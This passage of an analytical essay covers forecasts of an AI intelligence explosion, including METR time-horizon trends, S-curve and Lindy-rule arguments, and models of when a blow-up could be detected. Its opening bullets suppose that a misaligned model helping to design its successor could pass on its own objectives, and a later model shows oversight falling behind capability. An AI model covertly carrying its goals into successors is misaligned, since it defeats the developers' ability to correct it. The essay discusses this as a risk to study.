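- **Safety falls behind.** AI may speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment or governance, so people would be less prepared at each level of capability.
- **Bad aims are passed on.** A misaligned model that helps to design its successor could preserve its own objectives in it, and so corrupt every later model.
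- **Warning signs disappear.** If five years of progress happen in one, society may skip the weaker systems whose manageable failures would have prompted regulation.
- **Leads grow.** A company that starts a year behind its rival normally stays about a year behind, but it could fall many years behind in capability if the rival accelerates first.

All four depend on how much AI improves within a given time, not on what happens near t*. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that the world would have to make important decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for slow trial and error.

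Li and colleagues give a mathematical example in which safety falls behind even though the singularity has been avoided. They start with an automated workforce whose research would make AI capability grow explosively, then move a growing share of it to oversight, meaning work on aligning, controlling and monitoring AI, so that capability grows only exponentially, as e^t. They also assume that extra labour helps oversight research less than it helps capabilities research, and that new ideas become harder to find more quickly in oversight. The ratio of oversight to capability then shrinks towards zero, roughly as e^(−t/2), even though almost the whole workforce ends up on oversight. The exponents are invented and nobody has measured the real ones, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible.

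Ord recommends measuring how long each round of improvement takes. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining (the long initial training run) and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

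## What measurements of AI progress can and cannot show

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up or levelling off. Critics who argue for an S-curve and defenders who argue for acceleration now both use it as their main test case.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate on software tasks is 50%. METR finds this length by fitting a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Models usually finish tasks much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third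 of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the horizon's doubling time on the original 170 tasks with its doubling time on a revised set of 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
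| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Later models improved faster, which would mean super-exponential growth if the pattern continued. But changing the set of tasks also made the measured trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

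The longest tasks limit what the chart can show. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those; the rest are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the model's upper limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

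In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

METR then added longer tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If a working week is 40 hours, that is roughly the horizon we would expect by the autumn if Opus 4.6's 12 hours had doubled every 131 days. It is also at the high end of what one forecaster expected. *I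 underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the forecaster's earlier prediction as 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the same chart supports a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, or midpoint, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

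The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Horizons are measured in minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues warn that the two curves are not directly comparable, because each minimises a different kind of error. They also call the comparison between METR's exponential and their more complex model "not rigorous", since their model has more parameters. All the errors were calculated on the same 15 AI models used to fit the curves, so they don't show how well any curve predicts the next AI model.

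METR fits its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at any length. The S-curve scored better on errors in minutes, which depend almost entirely on the newest models and give almost no weight to the first five years of data. A tenfold overestimate for GPT-3.5, whose horizon is about 30 seconds, adds less than five minutes of error, while a 10% error for GPT-5.1 Codex Max adds 17 minutes.

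Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a model's horizon h is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is the ability that comes from ordinary training, and "reasoning" is the ability developers add by training a model to work through a problem in writing. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and the γs are constants. In the fitted model, the base curve has its inflection at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. The squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version with two exponentials.

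Ge and colleagues then proved a theorem about a product of k equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection, every factor grows like e^x, so the product grows like e^(kx). After each inflection, one more factor stops contributing to growth. With five factors, the growth rate falls from 5 to about 4, 3, 2 and 1, and then to zero after the last inflection. The product can look exponential for a long time, even though its percentage growth rate falls from the first inflection to the last. They conclude that exponential progress will end unless there are new breakthroughs, as it would in Kurzweil's stack of S-curves.

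Later models quickly passed the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's time-horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. An inflection in June 2025 therefore implies a ceiling of a little over 200 minutes.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
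| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours (5.3 on the revised tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Probably at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR had published the first of these estimates seven weeks before the date on the paper, though its confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. The Opus 4.6 estimate followed 11 days after the paper. The revised tasks explain only part of the gap. They raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would still leave it under six hours, about a seventh of GPT-6 Astra's horizon. The model with two technologies was not much more accurate, since METR still found steady doublings five months after the model's second inflection.

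Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts from this chart are fragile, and that more modest claim has held up. They considered continued exponential growth plausible. METR rejects logistic fits for a related reason. As long as no damping is visible, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings.

### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this S-curve first among plateaus that forecasters announced too early. Next are solar power forecasts, which repeatedly showed annual installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing, and then UN projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives the airspeed record as an example of a real plateau. It stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h after several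 generations of engines.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict a plateau is to understand the process behind the trend. For people who lack this understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, which holds that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old when he wrote, so the default forecast is another seven years.

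In the version he uses, the probability that a trend of age T lasts at least s more years is

T/(T + s).

With T = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%. The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 22%, the figure Alexander gives. He says he doesn't know what the underlying assumption of a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The result depends heavily on whether the seven years are an average or a median, and Alexander describes them as both. In the formula above, seven years is the median remaining time, and the average is infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long. If seven years were the average of a Pareto distribution, the median would be 2.9 years, and the chance of an end within two years would be 40%.

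The starting date matters just as much. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, and METR's doubling times suggest that the pace may have changed around the start of 2024. A trend that started then was about 2.4 years old in May 2026, which gives it a 45% chance of ending within two years.

The rule also assumes that people observe the trend at a random point in its life. Alexander gives the example of someone who happens to walk past a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago. It is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, because the person would have to have arrived at the very end of its cycle. Forecasters, however, study AI because it has recently grown fast enough to attract attention and money, so they may be observing it at a particular stage of its growth rather than a random one.

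Finally, the rule does not account for how far the trend would go. Seven more years at one doubling every 196 days would turn a 12-hour horizon into about 50 years of one person's work. At one doubling every 131 days, it would be about 4,400 years. World population shows how wrong the rule's forecasts can be. By 1960, population growth had been accelerating for almost two thousand years, so the rule would have given a 0.4% chance that the acceleration would end by 1968, when growth peaked. The median forecast would have been nearly two thousand more years of acceleration, even though von Foerster's curve reached infinity in 66 years.

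Alexander's demand for reasons is still reasonable despite these problems. Anyone who predicts an early plateau should explain what will cause it, for example by estimating how fast data centres will grow and algorithms will improve. A forecast of seven more years needs the same kind of support.

### What a tenfold increase is worth

Increases in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to 5 hours cover the same distance on METR's chart because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the first increase is much easier for AI.

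METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. The two statisticians instead estimated the shape of this relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range the relationship was close to a straight line. Their curve predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

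They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and o1 reached about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so most of that tenfold increase fell in the flat stretch, which took relatively little extra ability to cross. If the horizon kept growing at the same rate once models had crossed it, ability as measured by task difficulty must have grown faster afterwards. The same data can therefore show steady growth on one scale and acceleration on another.

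Ord makes a more general version of this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. The Elo scale for chess ratings, for example, is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. As chess computers' Elo ratings have risen linearly, their odds of winning have grown exponentially. Claims that they have improved only linearly are usually based on Elo points. The exponential growth in odds weakens Thorstad's argument that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess.

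The choice of scale affects whether growth counts as super-exponential, but usually not whether it reaches infinity. If A follows the hyperbola 1/(t* − t), its logarithm also becomes infinite at t*, though it grows more slowly. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other always does too.

The measured pace of progress can differ between skills. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

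In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in extrapolations of METR's trend. Naam attributes the gap to the tests, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can score.

By contrast, a METR study of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks. Data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, so the case for continuing acceleration depended on models that Anthropic had not released.

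### A horizon can become infinite

Suppose an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal error in every hour of a task, and this chance falls by two percentage points each month. Its 50% horizon is how long it can work before its chance of having failed reaches 50%.

| Month | Chance of completing an hour without a fatal error | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 8.3 hours |
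| 2 | 94% | 11.2 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 17 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The two columns describe the same system. The horizon follows almost a hyperbola and becomes infinite in month 5, when hourly reliability, which rises in a straight line, reaches 100%.

Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity. Ord thinks METR's time horizon could have one, just as the average time between failures becomes infinite when failures stop. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kind of task METR tests. The system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve harder problems with less computing power. An infinite horizon also wouldn't necessarily speed up research, because it measures the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how quickly the system works.

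The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a version of the horizon defined as the task length beyond which AI succeeds less often than people. Both succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the AI falls behind at some length if its success rate drops more steeply. This length grows without limit as the two slopes approach each other, and it becomes infinite when they match. The figure in the title is about 844,000 years. The post describes the trend in slopes as noisy and favors extrapolating the ordinary horizon instead.

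### Random improvements and the spread of dates

Even with a perfect measure of progress, nobody could predict the exact date of a blow-up. Li and colleagues show this with a version of the equation for fully automated research in which improvements arrive one at a time, after random waits. Each improvement multiplies software efficiency A by the same factor, and the average wait shrinks as A rises. Li and colleagues use the exponents from Chan and colleagues, which give r = 1.39, and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling in 4.5 months.

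If r is above 1, A still becomes infinite with certainty, though randomness changes the date. If r is 1 or less, A never becomes infinite.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average blow-up date | Range that contains 90% of dates | Chance of blow-up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Month 16.7 | Months 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 1.1 | Month 17.0 | Months 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
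| 2 | Month 19.0 | Months 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | Month 25.2 | Months 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Short and long waits mostly cancel out when progress consists of many small improvements, but the first few waits largely determine the date when it consists of a few large ones. If each improvement doubles A, the first takes 4.5 months on average but has a 5% chance of taking more than 13 months.

The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the date approaches. For doublings, the remaining time at every stage of the run is on average 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. A government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In this example, the expected doubling time is only 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would have to start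 before the run begins.

### How soon could anyone detect an explosion?

Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume that the observer sees every improvement and knows its exact date. The observer also knows the initial pace and how much faster improvements would arrive in an explosion. After a number of improvements fixed in advance, the observer decides once between the two possibilities, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

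| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average time of the decision | Average time left | Share of the run left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

The share left is the average remaining time divided by the average length of the whole run.

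The first few waits between improvements provide almost no evidence, because the pace has hardly changed yet. Later waits differ more from those of steady growth, so the total evidence grows roughly as the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement speeds up research only an eighth as much, the observer therefore needs about four times as many improvements to decide. By then the pace has risen less, and more of the run remains.

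The observer needs nine doublings, and so can decide only at the end of Chan and colleagues' 17-month schedule, when research has already sped up tenfold.

A real observer would know less. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that an observer who doesn't know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the size of the speed-up is also unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements is enough.

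Improvements are also difficult to count. OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-generated mathematics contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. An observer could count each manuscript or each family as one improvement. But a real observer could also use evidence that the test leaves out, such as inside knowledge of how a company does its research. Li and colleagues stress that their figures illustrate the theorems and are not forecasts.

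### When the expected wait is infinite

The dates so far assume that r is known exactly, but published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Without randomness, the time to the blow-up, t*, is inversely proportional to ε = λ − β, the amount by which the feedback exponent p exceeds 1. With initial growth of 15.4% a month, t* is about 17 months if ε is 0.39 and about 14 years if ε is 0.039.

Suppose ε is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.4. ε is half as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.4, but the wait is twice as long in the lower range, so both ranges add the same amount to the average wait. The range from 0.05 to 0.1 also adds that amount, as does each further halving. Since the halvings never end, the average wait is infinite, although the explosion is certain to happen at some finite date.

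Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever values of ε just above zero have a positive probability density. Their example distribution for r, which matches the range from 0.727 to 2.094, gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than 5 years and a 7% chance of more than 10. A forecaster can sensibly report these figures and the 26% chance of no blow-up, but an average date would be meaningless.

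### Why a stretch of data can't settle the matter

All these calculations assume that the speed of growth follows a power of A. Ord argues that measurements over a finite range can't settle whether A blows up, and his argument applies when the form of the equation is unknown. His example is a capability that grows by 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. In economists' models, this would count as hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows like e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and is finite at every date.

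A forecaster who fits a power law to this curve would keep predicting a singularity. At month 3, the measured feedback exponent is 2.1 and the growth rate is 30% a month, so the formula for t* gives a singularity at month 6. By then, A is only about six times its starting level, and the same calculation gives month 12. At month 12, it gives month 24. The measured exponent is above 1 every time, but it falls towards 1 fast enough to prevent a blow-up.

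A measured exponent below 1 does not rule out an explosion either, because growth can speed up at levels beyond the measured range. Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. Near the threshold, however, noise in the measurements makes the outcome extremely hard to predict.

Better data could reduce the uncertainty within a particular model. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the cases exploded in the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that growth rate alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Ord suggests also judging whether the model itself will continue to hold by tracking how the measured exponent changes over time, and how quickly and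 how far developers can shorten each round of improvement.
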